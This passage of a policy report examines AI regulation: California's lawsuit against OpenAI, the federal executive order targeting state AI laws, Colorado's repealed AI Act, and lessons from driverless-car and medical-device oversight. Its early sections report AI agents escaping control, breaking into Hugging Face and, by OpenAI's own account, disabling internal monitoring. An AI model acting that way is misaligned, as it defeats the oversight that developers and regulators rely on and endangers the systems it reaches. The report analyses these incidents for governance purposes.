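The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the total would be $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. If the court instead counted each misled customer, and there were a million in California, the total would be $2.5 billion. The order Bonta is seeking could matter more than the penalty. SB 53, the specialised law, gives no court or official the power to change how a developer tests its models, so he is using general law to seek that power.

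OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the big AI labs have found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Pusateri pointed to the company's new safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

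The complaint about being singled out is partly justified. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins of their own. But that does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Investigation by invitation and by subpoena

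Within about six weeks of the end of the attack, METR had published an account based on the agents' messages and transcripts. Seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, Bonta was still complaining that he had received redacted emails and blog posts. OpenAI had reasons to treat METR and Bonta differently. METR could embarrass the company but not punish it, and OpenAI had set the limits of METR's inquiry beforehand. Anything OpenAI gave Bonta might help the state win a large penalty.

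The attorney general has an advantage because OpenAI cannot set those limits on the state. Now that the state has sued, it can demand documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can order the company to comply. The state can ask about the events of May, the failed safeguards and senior managers' decisions. But OpenAI can contest each demand, and the case could take years, by which time the company will have replaced the models involved. Bonta's staff must also find people who can interpret the records, expertise that METR already had.

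A state could combine the two methods by giving technical investigators a legal right to the logs soon after a serious incident. METR wants companies to record these incidents systematically and submit the worst to a deeper investigation, ideally one that independent researchers carry out or at least review. This proposal is less forceful because a company that expected an embarrassing result could still refuse.

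Lawsuits may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and the count of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI. KQED observed in July that the silence of companies such as Google DeepMind and xAI did not show that their models had never escaped. As long as reporting escapes is optional, a company that reports them takes on a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids, because its disclosures give the state much more to use.

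## The federal attempt to displace state laws

California's suit against OpenAI relies on general state law, but the Trump administration has concentrated on laws that states write specifically for AI. On December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate struck the proposed moratorium, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It assigns federal officials tasks meant to get these laws struck down, make them costly to keep, or persuade Congress to override them.

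### The order's instructions

In the order, which the White House published, Trump complains that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. The order then assigns the following work.

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
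| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and pick out those the task force should consider | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for certain broadband funds | March 11, 2026 |
| All agencies | Consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants | None |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a possible national rule for what AI developers must report and disclose, which would override state laws that conflict with it | 90 days after Commerce's list |
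| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business conduct preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| Two White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state AI laws | None |

The draft law may not propose preempting state laws on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers can add other exceptions. These exceptions limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress, so the task force can still challenge a child safety law in court.

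The order targets state laws that conflict with its policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, a standard too vague for a legislature to know whether its bill would be targeted. The order is more specific in requiring Commerce to list laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly require disclosure, so Commerce could try to put them in the second group.

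### What the agencies have produced

Commerce missed its deadline and had still not released a list when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, after the Justice Department entered that case in late April 2026. The delay holds up other parts of the order, because the FCC's 90 days do not begin until Commerce publishes the list and the broadband penalty applies only to states whose laws are on it.

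The FCC's task is the most relevant to the frontier-model laws, because a federal disclosure standard could displace the transparency and incident reports those laws require. But the commission's powers concern communications by wire and radio, and no statute expressly puts AI models under its authority. AI developers or states could challenge a rule on that ground. Even a valid rule would change only what developers must disclose and to whom, and the order does not ask the FCC to test AI systems.

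The broadband money gives the administration more immediate leverage. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme to extend internet service, and about $21 billion of it remains. States hope to spend much of that on things other than building networks, and the order puts these "non-deployment" funds at risk. On March 6, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge, postponed its guidance on these funds, according to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*.

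In September the NTIA decided to spend some of the money on homes and businesses that still lacked service, and to deal with other uses once it knew what that would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* gives time limits of 97, 90 and 90 days for the successive stages of that process. If every stage took the full time, states would wait until mid-2027.

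States therefore don't know which laws could cost them money. The NTIA's chief of staff said early in 2026 that the agency meant to target only a handful. When a senator asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the standard was basically not to legislate on AI at all, Lutnick replied that everyone should "work together to come up with best practices", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*. A legislature counting on the money has some reason to hold back a bill in the meantime. But states that have passed no AI law are also waiting for their money, which makes the delay less effective as a threat.

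A state that lost funds would probably sue. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress attach conditions to federal money if they were clear and related to the purpose of the spending. The president set this condition, so a state could argue that Congress never authorised it. The order requires Commerce to describe how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects, which looks like an attempt to tie the condition to the purpose of the broadband funding. For other grants, an agency may ask a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

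The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July, nearly four months late, and took comments until the end of the month. Under the proposal, a company that adjusts its AI system to serve an undisclosed ideological aim may be deceiving customers who expect objective answers. The FTC said Colorado's AI Act appeared to coerce companies into doing this, and argued that federal law impliedly preempts such a law where the two conflict. Colorado had repealed the act by then. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called it "since-revised" in its account of the proposal.

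In March, the White House issued its recommendations to Congress as the National AI Legislative Framework. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg cites the framework and the task force as evidence of the administration's broader position on state regulation. The framework has no legal force, and Congress has not passed a law that generally preempts state AI laws.

The Justice Department's efforts have been the most visible. In April it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado. In August it supported another xAI suit, over Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The department filed a statement of interest (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026), which lets the government give the judge its view without becoming a party. At the time, the judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin,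 *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026).

It is uncertain how much of this the litigation task force did. Jenner & Block noted that the department's statement on the Colorado case did not mention the task force. In November the department created a separate group to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. That group will also be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

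### What Colorado's 2024 act required

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, regulated how companies used AI, whatever the size of the model. It covered "high-risk" systems, which made or substantially contributed to important decisions about a person's job, housing, credit, education, health care, insurance, legal services or essential government services. A simple program that ranked job applicants could fall under the act, while a powerful chatbot used to write advertisements would not. The act was close to the kind of law Newsom seemed to want when he vetoed SB 1047 because it did not account for how systems were used.

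The act put its main continuing duties on deployers, the companies using a system to make decisions about people. A deployer had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treated people, or in its effects on them, because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The act required the deployer to:

- run a programme for managing the risk of discrimination;
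- complete an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, including a description of how it monitored the system in use;
- review each system at least once a year to make sure it was not causing discrimination;
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days;
- tell people that it was using the system, explain decisions that went against them, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

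Some small deployers were exempt from the first three duties. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for their assessments and report known risks of discrimination to deployers and the attorney general. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

Suppose a mortgage lender starts using a scoring system in January and finds that it approves 60 per cent of both qualified men and qualified women. In March the supplier retrains the system on newer data. By December the approval rate for women has fallen to 45 per cent, while the rate for men has not changed. A rejected woman cannot see this pattern, but the lender can, because it has records of every decision, and Colorado's act would have required it to check them.

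Of the state laws described so far, this act came closest to requiring repeated assessment of a deployed system. Its weakness was that it did not require independent review. The deployer could do the review itself or pay a contractor, and a lender that found a problem had to report itself. The attorney general could demand the assessments and risk records, but the act did not provide for routine outside testing.

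### The lawsuit and the repeal

The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations about its effect on technology companies. Legislators first set it to begin on February 1, 2026, then postponed it to June 30 after failing to agree on changes. In March 2026 Polis released proposed text for a replacement.

On April 9, before legislators voted on a replacement, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. It made six claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company alleged that the act would make developers abandon objective truth-seeking to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

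The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. It objected that Colorado's law would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

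Three days later a court order paused the act (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Once the state issued final regulations or replaced the law, xAI would have 28 days to file a new request for an injunction or an amended complaint. On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the 2024 act would therefore never take effect.

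The administration can count the repeal as a success, though it is unclear how much it contributed. The suit put pressure on legislators, who faced having to defend the old act in court. But Polis had released the replacement language before xAI sued or the Justice Department became involved, and Colorado politicians had been trying to rewrite the act almost since it passed.

### What replaced the act

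The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" an important decision, meaning its output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. The law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes a shift from governance and impact assessments to notices, explanations, data correction and human review.

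According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a company can give the first notice publicly, wherever people encounter its service. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain it in plain language, including the technology's role. The person can ask how to correct wrong personal data, but cannot demand correction of a score or prediction.

In the mortgage example, a rejected woman would learn that a scoring system had influenced the decision. If the system had used the wrong income, she could have it corrected. But if her data were correct and the system had become worse at assessing women, the explanation she received would probably not reveal that, and this law would no longer require the lender to review the system each year. Federal and state discrimination laws would still apply, but someone would have to suspect a pattern and get the evidence before using them.

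The new law is broader in some ways. It covers companies of any size and nonprofits, and drops exemptions that the old act gave some federally regulated businesses. Weiser's office published draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. Weiser's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a promise would not be binding.

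xAI's case was still open on June 1. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that it might delay the new law. On November 20, though, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for January 1. California's own rules on automated decisions start the same day. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's, but generally require companies to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. The federal order has not stopped states from regulating how companies use AI.

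### How the legal arguments fare against precedent

The first ground for lawsuits that Trump's order suggests is interstate commerce. The closest precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the ban changed farming mostly outside California. All nine justices nevertheless rejected the argument that such an effect on other states makes a law almost automatically invalid. An AI developer that adopts California's safety procedures nationwide because running two sets would cost more is in much the same position as a pork farmer who rebuilds every pen.

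The pork producers came closer to winning with their other argument, that the burden on trade outweighed the local benefits. Five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against them because she saw no way for judges to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty. AI safety rules might be easier to weigh, since their benefits include preventing deaths and property damage. That could help a state with good evidence of danger, or a developer with good evidence that the rules cost a lot and prevent little.

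Colorado was well placed to answer this argument because its act protected Colorado residents from decisions about their own jobs and homes. The Justice Department did not raise effects on interstate commerce in its complaint, as Jenner & Block pointed out. A frontier law could be more vulnerable in some cases. For example, California would have a weaker local reason to demand a summary of a model's risks if a company trained the model in Texas and only its Texas staff used it.

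The free speech argument has more support in recent decisions, but its strength depends on what the law makes a company do. Colorado's act mostly regulated conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring regulates conduct, even though it requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. By the same reasoning, a state can regulate a lender's use of a discriminatory score even if the score is made of words or numbers. xAI would have a better case if Colorado applied its act to what a chatbot could say about race when nobody was using the answer to make a decision about a person.

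Disclosure duties raise a different problem because they make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state has considerable freedom to require businesses to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California considered a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express opinions on contested subjects. A notice that a lender used an automated system is much closer to the factual information covered by *Zauderer*.

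The argument from federal policy is the weakest, at least until Congress acts, because a state law can conflict with what the president wants without conflicting with any federal law. The administration's best precedent may be *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with presidential agreements with other countries. But that case concerned foreign affairs, where presidents have unusual authority, while discrimination in Colorado's housing market is a domestic matter.

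The FTC's proposal tries to connect the president's policy to a statute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the commission to withdraw it, arguing that the FTC could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had not displaced, and that a federal agency would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs were accurate enough (EFF, 2026). In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a similar assertion by the Food and Drug Administration that federal rules preempted state lawsuits over drug warnings. The FTC's theory also depends on companies not disclosing that they adjusted their systems to meet state law. A company that openly told its customers would have a good argument that it had deceived nobody, and it could then obey both laws.

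The Justice Department's equal protection claim was probably its strongest against Colorado, particularly over the exemption for diversity. The Supreme Court has become very suspicious of policies that treat people differently by race, even to promote diversity. The department's challenge to the duty to prevent unintentional differences goes much further. The Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that federal housing law lets people sue over such differences, though it warned against remedies that amount to racial quotas. A court that accepted the department's whole argument would also cast doubt on federal civil rights law. Because Colorado has repealed the old duty, courts may not need to decide the question in this case.

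### The frontier-model laws in court

None of these suits challenges the frontier-model laws of California, New York or Illinois, though a minor or very recent case may have been missed. xAI has sued California over AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. In its complaint, which Simpson quotes, xAI calls the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and also objects that it compels the company to speak.

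The main developers have had less reason to sue over the frontier laws. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, and the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027. A developer can sometimes challenge a law before it takes effect, as xAI did in Colorado, but must show a real threat of enforcement.

The Justice Department's equal protection claim against Colorado would not work against these laws, because they do not regulate differences between groups. The trade-secret argument against AB 2013 would also be harder to make against them, because all three states let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

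Compelled speech is the more serious risk. A summary of catastrophic risk involves judgement, unlike a release date or test result, which is a fact about the developer's own product. A company could argue, citing *X Corp.*, that the state is making it take a position in a public controversy. The states can answer that each company chooses its own methods and limits, and reports its own conclusions. If a court rejected that answer, it might strike down the requirement to publish risk summaries but leave the requirement to report incidents in place. California would still receive reports of the worst accidents, but it would lose much of the information that might warn it of one beforehand.

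## Driverless cars and medical software: two working divisions of responsibility

Regulators of cars and medical devices have dealt for decades with products that pass their tests and then fail in use. Both fields now include AI systems whose makers keep changing the software after release. The regulators' record gives some evidence of how federal and state offices can share the work of assessing these systems, and of what they miss.

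### Who regulates a driverless car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the federal Transportation Department, sets safety standards for vehicles under a 1966 statute. It does not approve cars before sale, so manufacturers certify that their cars meet the standards. If a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall and repair it, even if the car met every standard. NHTSA can investigate, demand documents, order a recall and seek fines.

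States decide which drivers and vehicles may use their roads. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars, and separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. In November 2025 the DMV let Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, cover more of the state, but CBS News reported that Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to offer rides in San Diego. A letter from the CPUC (2026) deals with Waymo's request to extend its passenger safety plan to new areas and a new vehicle.

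Under the 1966 statute's preemption clause (OpenJurist, *49 USC 30103*), once a federal standard is in effect, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with an identical standard. Where NHTSA has set no standard, the clause leaves states free to act. Waymo's recall reports on school buses and freeway construction zones describe defects and leave blank the field for a violated federal standard. If NHTSA wrote a standard for how automated cars must respond to school buses, California could no longer apply a different one, and companies might argue that parts of the state's permit process amounted to a different standard.

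The statute also has a savings clause for lawsuits, under which meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", according to the official text on govinfo. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no driver's airbag. The Supreme Court held that the preemption clause did not bar her suit, but that the suit failed because it would have obstructed a federal plan to phase in a mixture of airbags and other restraints. State suits can still proceed in some cases, for example where federal law sets only a minimum, according to a summary of the case held by the George W. Bush Library.

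### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet.

An NHTSA order already required companies to report specified crashes of automated vehicles within one day and to update the report on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement with Cruise, sets out what the company disclosed. On October 3, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the dragging. The written report it filed later that day described the crash but left out the dragging, as did its ten-day report on October 11. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on November 3.

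Cruise also met DMV officials on October 3. In its suspension order, the DMV said that Cruise had not shown the officials the second movement, and that the DMV had learned of it from another government agency and then asked for the longer video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise's staff had meant to show the whole video but had internet trouble, and that none of them mentioned the dragging.

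On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Three concern danger to the public, and the fourth is that the company "misrepresented" safety information. The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver in the car.

Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and about a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. In 2024, Cruise paid penalties of $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

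These fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise was hurt more by losing its permits, which the state took away in 22 days. The DMV's order applied only in California, while the recall covered Cruise's cars everywhere. The DMV learned of the dragging from officials at another agency, who had fuller information. Under California's SB 53, a developer reports an incident to a single office, which receives a short statement and no recording to compare it with.

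NHTSA's settlement also gave it two years of information that no state office gets from an AI developer. Every 90 days Cruise had to report:

- each material update to its driving software;
- known traffic violations, including ones that the police had not cited;
- the measurements it used to judge safety, with the levels at which it would expand or cut back its service.

Cruise agreed to these terms only after it had concealed something, and NHTSA's general crash order does not require them of other companies.

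### An update that made the cars worse

Waymo's driverless cars are a real case of the problem in the help-desk example, where a system changed after its January test. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software calculated that the car was in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed by Waymo, states that the feature responsible was older but did not cause this behaviour until the August release.

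On September 22, Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus. The federal regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from television, after an Atlanta station broadcast a video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and its *ODI Resume* (2025), the form recording the investigation, lists "Media Reports" as the prompt.

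Waymo owns all the cars and updates them remotely, so it was able to repair the 3,067 affected vehicles before announcing a recall. It updated them between November 5 and November 17, decided on the recall on December 2, after its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and filed the report eight days later. Waymo took even longer to file a May 2025 recall of 1,212 vehicles, which concerned software that predated a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

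The school-bus repair may not have worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official then wrote to ask Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, says it is examining another incident, from January 12, 2026, and similar ones in Austin. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

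The federal crash order was little help here because none of the cars had crashed. SB 53's incident reporting has a similar weakness. The order works better after a collision. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, the deadline under a looser version of the order adopted in 2025.

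Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That could be true even if a new release made them worse around school buses, because a fault in one uncommon situation barely changes an average over millions of miles. School officials noticed the fault because they were watching how the cars behaved around school buses.

### The freeway ban

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and put them back from June 25. It filed a recall covering 3,871 vehicles a week later, on July 2. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). NHTSA does not have to approve a software repair before the cars return to the road.

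The problem came back, and Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none involving a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. The next day a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on purpose, and video of it spread on social media.

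The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard". They may still use ordinary streets. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the department that it has corrected the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The company can continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

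Waymo chose to stop freeway trips in other states as well. Days after the ban, it filed two more federal recalls, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Each covered what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a defect Waymo had already fixed. The other was for the freeway defect, and the remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Rivers notes that Waymo took a similar approach in May, when it recalled cars that could drive into flooded roads.

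The federal and state processes place the burden of proof differently. After a recall, the company judges its own repair, and NHTSA has to open a new inquiry if it suspects the repair failed. A company restricted by California has to convince the state's DMV before it can start again. California's approach would probably have worked better in June, although no public evidence shows how well the DMV can evaluate driving software.

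Other companies, such as Tesla, also answer to both federal and state regulators. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over reports that they ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road while using driver-assistance software. California's DMV meanwhile challenged Tesla's advertising, and that December it adopted a judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" misled customers.

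### California's newest rules

The freeway ban was much narrower than the suspension of Cruise. California's April 2026 rules expressly allow the DMV to limit how many vehicles a company operates, where, how fast and in what weather. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized driverless cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

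The rules also give the state better information once cars are in use. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must report system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles driven. These reports could reveal a problem before it causes a crash, and the mileage lets officials calculate how often these events occur per mile.

Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes. A separate law, SB 1246, adds local fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and stricter duties for remote operators from 2028, as IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) explains. The Teamsters union is suing the DMV over the part of its rules that opens California to driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters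 sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

### How the FDA clears medical software

Companies generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell software that diagnoses or treats disease, while NHTSA has no power to require permission before a sale. The 2016 Cures Act exempts some programs that advise doctors from the FDA's requirement if the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice.

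A company usually gets permission in one of three ways. For most products, it seeks clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If no similar device exists and the risk is low or moderate, it can ask the FDA to create a new category. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. Most of them analyse medical images, and nearly all came through clearance.

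Medical software is cleared for a stated use. Software cleared to flag possible bleeding in brain scans does only that, and the company can test it on scans for which specialists have already agreed whether there is bleeding.

### Approving updates in advance

A company that significantly changes its device normally needs a new review. That requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress confirmed the FDA's authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a company make specified changes without applying again. Under FDA guidance, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

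Suppose the brain-scan software catches 92 per cent of bleeds, and its maker wants to retrain it every year so that it works with new brands of scanner. In the plan, the company promises to test each new version on 2,000 scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to release it only if it catches at least 90 per cent of bleeds and raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans.

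| Later change | Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain for a new scanner | Catches 91 per cent, with 8 per cent false alarms | Release it under the plan |
| Retrain for a second scanner | Catches 88 per cent, with 6 per cent false alarms | Not release it under the plan |
| Add detection of skull fractures | Outside the plan | Apply to the FDA |

Under the state AI laws, a developer can loosen its own limits without approval. The maker of the brain-scan software, by contrast, needs the FDA's agreement to the 90 per cent limit and would generally have to return to the FDA to lower it. A similar requirement for AI developers would address the problem of weak frameworks, which an Illinois auditor has no basis for rejecting if the developer follows them fully.

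The company still runs the tests, and the FDA might not look at the results unless it inspects the company's records. The plan also covers only changes the company makes to the software. If a hospital starts using the software on much younger patients, or changes how it takes scans, accuracy may fall even though the software hasn't changed.

### Reports of harm and what they miss

Federal rules require device makers to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. The FDA puts many of these reports in a public database.

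This reporting system is much stronger on paper than the incident reporting in the frontier AI laws, but it seems to work poorly for AI. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the database's records on about 950 devices and concluded that the existing system was inadequate for judging their safety and effectiveness.

A wrong answer from medical software often looks like an ordinary medical error. Suppose 50 patients a month have a brain bleed, and the software's detection rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent over a year. It now misses ten bleeds a month instead of five. A doctor who sees one of the extra five can't know that the software would have caught that bleed a year earlier, and may blame the difficulty of the scan. To see the decline, somebody has to compare the software's answers with the patients' final diagnoses,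 and the reporting rules don't require that.

Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Hundreds of hospitals were using it, and the FDA had not reviewed it. The study shows the value of letting hospitals test a system on their own patients, but few have research staff like Michigan's.

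Recalls provide some evidence about devices that the FDA did review. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43 per cent of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls could mean that companies find faults quickly or that the FDA authorises weak products. The study favours the second explanation because most of the recalled devices had no published clinical testing. Under either explanation, recall figures leave out faults that nobody found.

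### *Riegel v. Medtronic* and the limits on state claims

The federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with FDA premarket approval burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law, alleging that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture were defective.

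The Supreme Court ruled against them eight to one. Premarket approval imposes federal requirements specific to the device, because the manufacturer has to make it almost exactly as the FDA approved it. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect impose a different requirement. States can still let patients sue over a breach of the FDA's own requirements, but the company usually holds the evidence a patient needs to prove the breach. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress had not meant to take away people's right to compensation.

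Most makers of AI devices do not get this protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed state claims over a pacemaker that came to market through clearance, because the FDA had mainly checked whether it resembled an older device. At the time, the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average clearance and 1,200 on a premarket approval. A patient harmed by the brain-scan software could therefore probably sue under state law.

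Together, the two cases make protection from state claims depend on how closely a federal agency has examined the product. For cars, the savings clause preserves most lawsuits even when the manufacturer has met every federal standard. States also regulate doctors and hospitals directly. California, for example, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written certain messages about their health.

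### What could carry over to general-purpose models

The malfunction rule for medical devices would be fairly easy to adapt. An AI developer would have to report any failure likely to cause serious harm if it happened again, even if no one was hurt the first time. That would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, since agents that got into a hospital's network the same way could disable equipment. Legislators could also copy the reporting duty on hospitals. In the help-desk example, the hospital group would have to tell the developer when the system deleted patient records.

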